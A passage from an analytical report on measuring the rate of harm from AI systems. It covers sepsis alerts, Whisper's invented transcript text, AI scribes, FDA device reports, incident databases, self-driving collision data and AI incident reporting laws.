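The new version did better at all four health systems, where 13% to 26% of its alerts were right, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Differences between patients can't explain this, because both versions scored the same patients while the old one ran silently in the background. The comparison could still be biased, because doctors saw only the new version's alerts. Those alerts might have prompted them to order tests and antibiotics, and such orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. But sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels, which suggests that any such effect was small.

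In the two Michigan studies, 12% of the old version's alerts were right in 2021, and 13% of the new version's were right in 2026. The new version caught 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%, and both versions flagged 17% of patients without sepsis. The share of correct alerts barely rose because a smaller share of patients in the later study had sepsis. If 6.6% had had it, as in the earlier study, about 20% of the new version's alerts would have been right.

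The 60% figure leaves out patients whom the tool couldn't assess. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the tool caught only 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

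The error rate here also depends on whether we count encounters or individual scores. At Michigan, 13% of encounters with an alert involved sepsis, but only about one in 35 individual scores above the threshold came in the 12 hours before sepsis began. At MetroHealth, one in 21 such scores did. The per-encounter rate is more useful for deciding whom to put on a watchlist, and the per-score rate for estimating how many alerts a nurse would have to check. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, but most alerts would still be false.

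The researchers also compared groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but not by insurance status. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no other major differences. The comparison could miss some unfairness because their definition of sepsis requires that doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the overlooked cases wouldn't count as sepsis. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd et al., 2023) did find differences between demographic groups for another hospital tool, which predicts whether a patient's condition will get worse.

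Even within one hospital, a tool's accuracy can vary by department. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* studied a different sepsis model and found that common signs such as white blood cell counts didn't distinguish patients with sepsis in some departments. Fixed-rule scores were less accurate in those departments, while machine-learning models were more stable.

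### Invented text in Whisper transcripts

Error rates can also depend on how patients speak. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. In spring 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 recordings through Whisper, most of them about one sentence long. Whisper invented phrases or sentences in its transcripts of 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of those of the control group. The gap was slightly wider, 1.8% against 1.1%, when the researchers matched speakers on characteristics such as age, gender and education. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up health condition.

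The researchers suspect that pauses are one reason Whisper adds words that nobody said. Recordings of people with aphasia had no detectable speech for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the control group.

Which group fares worse depends on the denominator. The recordings of people with aphasia were twice as long on average but contained fewer words. The study's figures give these approximate rates:

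| Recordings with invented text | People with aphasia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100 recordings | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Per hour of audio | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Per 1,000 words spoken | 1.4 | 0.8 |

People with aphasia had nearly twice as much invented text per word as the control group, although the control group had more per hour. The per-word rate is probably the better measure for a patient who has a certain amount to tell a doctor, however long it takes.

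In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings that had produced invented text, and only 12 did so again. Retesting only past failures can exaggerate improvement, as it can in OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations, but chance can't explain a drop to 6%. In the spring, a recording that produced invented text in one of two runs had about an 80% chance of doing so in the other. They also retested 250 randomly chosen recordings and found new invented text in one. That sample is too small to rule out a rate of 2%, so it doesn't show how common new failures had become.

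Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested Whisper and five other speech recognition services on similar interviews. Their transcripts date from October 2023, so the results describe older versions of the services. Whisper was the only service in which they found invented text. They confirmed 56 cases, 53 of them in recordings of people with aphasia, who made 70% of all the recordings. The true number may be higher because they checked only some of the transcripts by hand.

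Ordinary transcription errors varied even more with the kind of aphasia. On average, the six services got 7% of words wrong for the control group, 12% for people with the mildest kind of aphasia and 31% for people with the most severe. Whisper was the third most accurate service for the mildest kind and the least accurate for the most severe. A clinic that treats people after severe strokes could therefore choose badly if it relied on an overall ranking.

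Audio without speech produces far more invented text, and the rate depends on the test. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 87% of such clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test of the same version that found 40%. Both are elicited rates, and estimating a clinic's rate would also require knowing how much of its recorded audio is silence or noise.

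### Notes written by AI scribes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinician's notes, so they can transcribe a patient's words wrongly or summarise a correct transcript wrongly. Mei and colleagues cite an Associated Press report that Nabla, a scribe built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits. Whisper's rate of about 1% is per recording of about ten seconds, and a visit lasts much longer, so multiplying that rate by the number of visits wouldn't give the number of affected notes. Nabla's software may also perform differently from the version of Whisper that researchers tested.

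Published error rates for AI scribes use different units and definitions. *Beyond human ears* reports that around 1% to 3% of content was invented in some studies, but warns that some count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as audio got 46 of 2,160 data points (2%) wrong in simulated medication histories. At that rate, if each note contained 20 data points and errors were independent, about a third of notes would have at least one error. The errors also differed in importance. Nine were wrong dates of birth, and one replaced a patient's prawn allergy with no known allergies.

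For transcription alone, earlier studies found error rates from 8.9% to 48%, according to *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found that all six left out words or information.

Language is another source of error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* simulated consultations in English and Spanish in which the interpreter made mistakes, and the scribes copied those mistakes into the notes. More than 26 million people in the United States prefer a language other than English. A hospital could learn little about the accuracy of these patients' notes from a scribe's error rate in English-only consultations, because an interpreter's mistakes can make the notes wrong even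 if the scribe transcribes every word correctly.

These studies can't show which specialties get the worst notes, because they used different tasks and definitions. In dentistry, the review *For the record* found no studies of AI-written notes. AI error rates also need to be compared with those of clinicians' own notes. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that existing notes in intensive care often leave out information. A scribe that omits one fact in 20 could be more complete than clinicians' notes in one department and less complete in another.

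### Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 823 AI devices and 943 reports from between 2010 and 2023. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275) account for 63% of the reports.

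In the study's table, the four product codes with the most reports account for 776 of the reports on AI devices, or 82%, and a code can cover more than one device. Reports on AI devices are therefore highly concentrated, but on these figures no more so than reports on devices without AI, where the study attributes about 85% to fewer than five devices. The table doesn't support the study's statement that the equivalent share for AI devices is over 98%.

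Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the two products are unsafe. Their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and the database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device. The glucose monitor's 275 reports would be about 0.3 per 100,000 readings if people had taken 100 million readings, but 27.5 per 100,000 if they had taken one million. A low count can also be misleading. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

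*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events. This is a share of devices rather than a rate of harm to patients, so a device used on ten patients counts as much as one used on ten million.

Researchers also can't easily sort the reports by context. All 943 lack the location of the event, 73% don't show whether a health professional made the report, and 32% have no date. The label for the type of event is often unreliable too. The two reports classed as deaths both involve the glucose monitor, and both describe the death as unrelated to the device. HeartFlow, a company that analyses blood flow to the heart, reported an injury after a patient wrongly received a negative result. The company investigated and attributed the error to a human analyst, not the software.

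A system that relies on reports of individual errors will also miss errors that are visible only across many patients. Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, since an 80% chance means that some patients will be healthy. Together, the predictions are badly wrong, but the reporting rules give nobody a reason to report them. The same problem arises when a tool becomes less accurate because a hospital starts using it on different patients.

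To detect such changes, Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report quarterly on major training data updates and on changes in how and where people use a device. They also want manufacturers to assess performance across demographic and socioeconomic groups. According to Santoro, no major regulator had a method for turning adverse events into rates as of April 2026. Duke-Margolis (2026) recommends that health systems set up their own processes to identify and track safety events linked to AI. Hospitals are well placed to do this because they hold the patient records, but they would also have to log each AI-assisted decision, including the many that cause no harm.

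## Incident databases: what counts without exposure can show

US manufacturers are legally required to report harm from medical devices, including devices that use AI. For most other kinds of AI, the main public record of harm is a database of news stories.

### How the databases collect incidents

Contributors send news articles, court filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each one describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains how the editors work. By 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. 123 named contributors had sent 84% of those submissions, and most of these contributors passed on articles they came across. Coverage therefore depends heavily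 on what a small group of people happens to read.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects and classifies incidents automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. In 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

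Some of the monitor's entries are duplicates. The software processes news in four-day windows, so a death, the lawsuit over it and the settlement can become three incidents. It also picks up general articles about a problem. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

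A single entry can also cover any number of harms. The researchers had a language model estimate the number of harms covered by each of the AI Incident Database's 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025. The total was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of these came from two general stories, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

Careful editing can't fully settle what counts as one incident. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families who received childcare benefits, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this is one incident or one for each family. It is also hard to date, because nobody knows exactly when the algorithm's role began or when the harm can be said to have ended. The editors have proposed recording repeats of a known failure as "variants"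 of a single incident. That keeps the list manageable, but it makes the number of incidents an even poorer guide to the number of harms.

Most harms never reach either database. Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions for inclusion:

- Someone can detect the harm.
- Someone recognises that AI was involved.
- A record of it survives.
- Someone reports it.
- The database picks up the report.
- The event fits the database's definition.

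The probabilities of meeting these conditions multiply. If a harm has a 90% chance of meeting each one, about 53% of such harms reach the database. At 50% each, only 1.6% do. A fatal robotaxi crash in San Francisco is closer to the first case, and a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises some postcodes in a non-English-speaking country is closer to the second, or worse.

### Three causes of a rising count

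The number of entries is a product of three quantities:

entries = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

A rise in any of them raises the count. In this invented example, the number of entries doubles for a different reason in each column:

| | Before | More harm per use | More use | More reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 100 million | 200 million | 100 million |
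| Harms per million uses | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of harms reported | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Entries | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Someone who sees only the bottom row can't tell the last three columns apart. The count would also double if use quadrupled while the rate of harm halved.

The share of harms reported also varies by context, so the full formula is a sum:

entries = Σ E_c × r_c × q_c

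Here E_c is the exposure in context c, r_c is the rate of harm there, and q_c is the share of those harms that reach the database. If a chatbot's users shift from accountants to teenagers, the database's count can rise even if the number of harms stays the same, because journalists are more likely to write about a harmed teenager than about a wrong tax return.

Reporting might account for much of the change in self-harm entries. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates imply that harmful conversations about self-harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025. If the share reported had stayed constant, the AI Incident Database's two entries for 2024 would have become three or four in 2025, instead of 12. The rest of the increase would then come from more reporting, the inclusion of general stories and safety tests, or chance. This comparison is rough because the individual entries mostly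 concern injuries, not harmful replies.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. These shares measure media attention, so a theme's share can fall while its number of harms grows if journalists turn to other topics.

Such figures easily gain authority as others repeat them. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database said in an informal blog post that fraud using deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that imitate real people) had become a default business model. Four days later, The Guardian called the post a "study" and reported that it had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

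### Shares of 499 generative AI incidents

The most detailed breakdown of generative AI incidents comes from Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They took every incident they could identify as involving generative AI, 499 in total, from two human-edited collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two researchers classified each incident by who suffered harm, what kind of harm it was and what went wrong.

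Malicious use, such as fraud or non-consensual pornography, contributed to 198 incidents (40%). Hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, contributed to 56 (11%). Li and colleagues warn that their data probably don't reflect real-world frequencies, so these counts don't show that malicious use is 3.5 times as common as harmful hallucination. Deepfakes of famous people make good news stories, while an employee who relies on an invented figure may never notice the error, or may hide it.

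Differences in how often harms are reported can easily reverse the order. For example, if malicious use caused 200,000 harms and one in 1,000 reached a database, there would be 200 entries. If hallucination caused 5.6 million harms and one in 100,000 reached the database, there would be only 56 entries, even though hallucination harms were 28 times as common. Even the true numbers of harms would not give rates, because nobody has counted how often people use generative AI for each purpose.

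The mix of products affects the shares too. Text systems account for 219 of the incidents, and hallucination is prominent in those incidents. Malicious use is the most common failure for image, video and audio systems. If the database's contributors became more interested in video, the overall share of malicious use would probably rise, even if no kind of system had become more dangerous.

Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who weren't using the AI system, such as the subject of a deepfake. They contrast this with Velázquez and colleagues' analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which the person harmed was usually the user. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, but Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

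The researchers also had to guess whether harm occurred. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down. Nobody could tell whether the decision was wrong, so the researchers assumed the worst and classified the incident as harmful.

Incident databases are more useful for showing how harms happen than how often they happen. When lawyers submitted invented court cases, for example, a model had to produce the false citations and a lawyer had to file them without checking. That explanation holds however often it happened, and a check by the lawyer could prevent the harm even if the model doesn't improve.

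### News reports compared with California's collision records

Self-driving cars allow a direct test of whether news-based incident counts track the events they are meant to represent. California requires companies that test these cars on its roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage once a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reports, which covered 793 collisions, with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

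The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Variation in one count accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late reporting doesn't explain the weak correlation, because even with delays of up to six months allowed for, the highest correlation was 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

They also tested whether the database could show which stage a risk had reached. Borrowing from epidemiology, they defined six phases, including "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", in which harm persists but safeguards keep it low. They used fixed rules to assign each month to a phase, based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. They applied the rules separately to the news-based incidents and the DMV collisions.

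The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would happen by chance, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each series assigns each phase, and here it was 9.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no more than chance.

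The kappa of 0.062 is low partly because of the rules for assigning phases. In 46 months, more than half of the total, the database had no incidents, so the rules assigned it the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series had collisions every month and never received that phase, so the two could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months they agreed about 13 times, compared with roughly eight expected by chance. That agreement is still weak, but not as weak as the kappa suggests.

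The reported period also contains an error. Abraham and colleagues count 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but there are only 74. Their percentages fit 85, so either the dates are wrong or the analysis includes 11 extra months. Correcting the error is unlikely to turn near-chance agreement into good agreement.

A more serious problem is that the two series don't cover the same events. The database's 75 incidents include a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Neither is a collision involving a self-driving test car in California. News outlets also have little reason to cover a scraped bumper, which companies must report to the DMV. The test therefore shows that the database is a poor guide to the number of collisions, but not that it misses serious ones.

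The suspension of Cruise, the robotaxi company whose car dragged a pedestrian, is a clearer example. After Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, its collisions in the DMV data fell from six to eight a month to almost none. But the average number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly between the six months before the suspension and the six months after. The researchers attribute this to a spike in media coverage. The rise was small enough to be due to chance, but anyone relying on the database would have missed the steep fall in Cruise's collisions.

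### The apparent fall per mile

Abraham and colleagues divided the database's incidents by the DMV's mileage, their measure of exposure. They counted 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles from December 2020 to November 2024, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while the rate appeared to fall by 0.023 per million miles each month. They conclude that growth in driving, rather than greater risk, explains the number of incidents.

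The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The fall has a p-value of 0.274, meaning that if the true rate had been constant, a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time. With about 20 incidents in each half of the period and similar mileage, only a fall of roughly half would clearly stand out from chance. The incidents also come from several places, but the miles come only from California. If a company expanded in Arizona, its incidents there would raise the rate without adding any miles.

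The figure of 1.67 can't be compared with human crash rates either, because the 39 incidents include software faults and near misses that no human driver would report to the police.

### Whether experts can read the record

Abraham and colleagues don't think databases are useless. They argue that people who know an industry can interpret its incidents even when a statistical method can't. To demonstrate this, they read the incident reports themselves, excluded Tesla because a human supervises its cars, and concentrated on California. They identified three turning points:

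- February 2016, when Waymo's first incident showed that its cars were on public roads.
- June 2022, when a collision showed that Cruise had begun to operate at scale.
- October 2023, when the pedestrian accident led Cruise to withdraw.

It is sensible to use the database to find out where systems are deployed. A report of a robotaxi crash in a new city shows that robotaxis now operate there, even if nobody has published the mileage. Abraham and colleagues claim that reading reports this way reveals boundaries that the statistics don't show.

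The researchers assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in incidents mainly reflect changes in mileage. But a monitoring system is supposed to detect whether the cars became more dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that their interpretation identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

The demonstration is also weak evidence that a panel of experts would succeed, because the researchers did the reading themselves and already had the DMV data. In a better test, several outside experts who hadn't seen those data would each use the database to identify when the risk changed, and kappa would measure how well they agreed with one another and with the DMV record.

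### GitHub stars as a measure of deepfake use

Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used a proxy for exposure based on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can mark a project with a star. They added up the stars for eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months to allow for tools going out of use. They then fitted a statistical model to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, using the weighted total to measure exposure and Google searches for "deepfake" to measure public attention.

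They report that deepfake risk rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. Incidents were rare before about 2022 and common afterwards under most of the settings they tried, but the exact date of the change varied. When they varied the half-life, the main change came in February 2022 with half-lives of 6 or 12 months, and in September 2021 with the 24 months used in the main analysis.

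Comparing incidents with stars can show roughly whether incidents grew faster than interest in open-source tools. It would also show the correct trend in incidents per deepfake if deepfake use had always been proportional to the number of stars.

The number of deepfakes made per GitHub star is unlikely to be constant. Someone can star a project and never use it, or make thousands of fake videos without starring anything. Many people make deepfakes through commercial apps and don't know that GitHub exists. If each star corresponded to ten deepfakes a month in 2021 and 100 in 2024, the incident rate per star would rise tenfold even if the risk per deepfake hadn't changed. Star counts also don't measure context, such as whether people used a tool for film effects, fraud or pornography.

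In the most recent data, the conclusion depends heavily on the denominator. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the series, but the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the number of stars had grown too. The researchers divided the series into five periods and, under their rules, classified this one as "rare and mitigated". They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the risk really returned to normal or the number of stars just grew faster than the number of incidents.

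The adjusted figure isn't an ordinary rate either. It compares the actual number of incidents with the number that the model predicted, and the model already includes a trend over time:

adjusted risk = log(actual incidents) − log(predicted incidents)

A positive adjusted risk means only that a month had more incidents than the fitted curve predicts. If harm per deepfake rose steadily, the model's trend would account for much of the rise, and the adjusted risk would barely change.

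This makes the findings on policy doubtful as well. Abraham and colleagues report that risk fell sharply after TikTok restricted deepfakes in August 2020, and conclude that action by platforms can work. But the database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around then, so the six months they compared probably contained one or two news-reported incidents in total, too few to show whether TikTok's policy helped.

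### What reporting laws will collect

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on journalists, but it would produce rates only if companies also reported how much people use their systems. Existing laws mostly don't require this.

The EU AI Act has the broadest reporting rules. Under Article 73, companies must report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Neither article requires reports to include the number of users or uses, or a breakdown by type of user. Mengesha and colleagues add that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious, and that no authority has to combine or publish the reports.

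Article 72 comes closer to providing the data needed to calculate a rate, because it obliges providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, which could include exposure and context. But neither the article nor the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models specifies a method, so two companies could comply and still produce figures that aren't comparable.

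The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until those dates.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover only a handful of frontier AI developers and apply to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might qualify, but a chatbot's bad advice to a suicidal user almost certainly would not. SB 53 requires reports to state whether an incident involved the company's internal use of its model, which is useful context, but neither law appears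 to require figures on how much a model is used.

Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service and what procedures they have for responding to suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report how many users they have or separate teenagers from adults. A report of 50,000 referrals could therefore come from 10 million users or from half a million. An operator could also have a high count because many of its users are in crisis or because its software is good at recognising those who are, so the safest operator might report the most referrals.

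As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction outside these places that required companies to report AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also includes China, where providers of generative AI must report illegal content to the government. The two sources differ partly on whether illegal content counts as an incident.

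### Proposals for better reporting

Abraham and colleagues want the EU to extend Article 73 to all kinds of incidents, with common categories and deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. They suggest legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. Reports would also describe the system, including its size and whether anyone had audited it before release.

These details would help investigators, but incident reports can't supply a denominator, because exposure also includes uses in which nothing went wrong. Companies would have to report use separately and regularly, even in months without incidents, and break it down by the same contexts as the incidents. For a chatbot, they might report the number of conversations by product and age group.

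Better coverage would also make the numerator easier to interpret. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration. With coverage that high, a doubling of reports can't come mainly from better reporting, since even perfect reporting would add only about 10%. The agency gets reports from at least ten sources besides its main system. Air traffic staff, for example, supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%.

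Several sources can also help estimate how many incidents all of them missed. Suppose that doctors report 100 incidents, patients report 80, and 40 appear in both sets. Patients therefore reported 40% of the incidents that doctors knew about. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is

80 ÷ 0.4 = 200

Doctors and patients together reported 140 different incidents, so about 60 went unreported. Epidemiologists call this method capture–recapture, and it assumes that the two groups report independently. If serious incidents are more likely to appear in both sets, the true total is higher than this estimate. The method would work badly for the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, because both depend on much the same news.

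Wei and Heim suggest using separate systems to learn from incidents and to punish companies. If a voluntary report can lead to a fine, companies will send fewer reports, and the count may fall without any improvement in safety. The aviation agency alone runs eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers.

### Cost, secrecy and privacy

Requiring exposure data would cost money and burden some companies more than others. OpenAI already counts its weekly users, but a small company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know how its customers use it. Regulators could limit the cost by exempting small products or accepting estimates from random samples. An exemption would leave gaps in the data, though, if people at high risk prefer small platforms.

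Companies may also object that usage figures are trade secrets. Waymo publishes its mileage by city, so disclosure is possible in at least one competitive industry, but Waymo benefits from publishing good results, and a company with a worse record has more reason to refuse. Regulators could receive exact figures in confidence and publish only ranges. A range of 10 to 20 million users would be precise enough for many purposes if the public otherwise couldn't tell whether a product had one million users or 100 million.

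Privacy is harder to protect when reporting context than when reporting exposure, because exposure can be given as a total, which reveals nothing about any individual. Agencies often protect people by withholding figures for very small groups. Doing that here would hide the rates for some of the groups whose separate figures matter most, such as young teenagers with a history of psychosis.

A reporting requirement also gives companies a reason to choose a denominator that makes their incident rate look low. A search company that generates an AI summary for every query could count each summary as a use, including those nobody reads. Regulators would have to define what counts as a use for each kind of product and check the reported figures, as tax authorities check company accounts.
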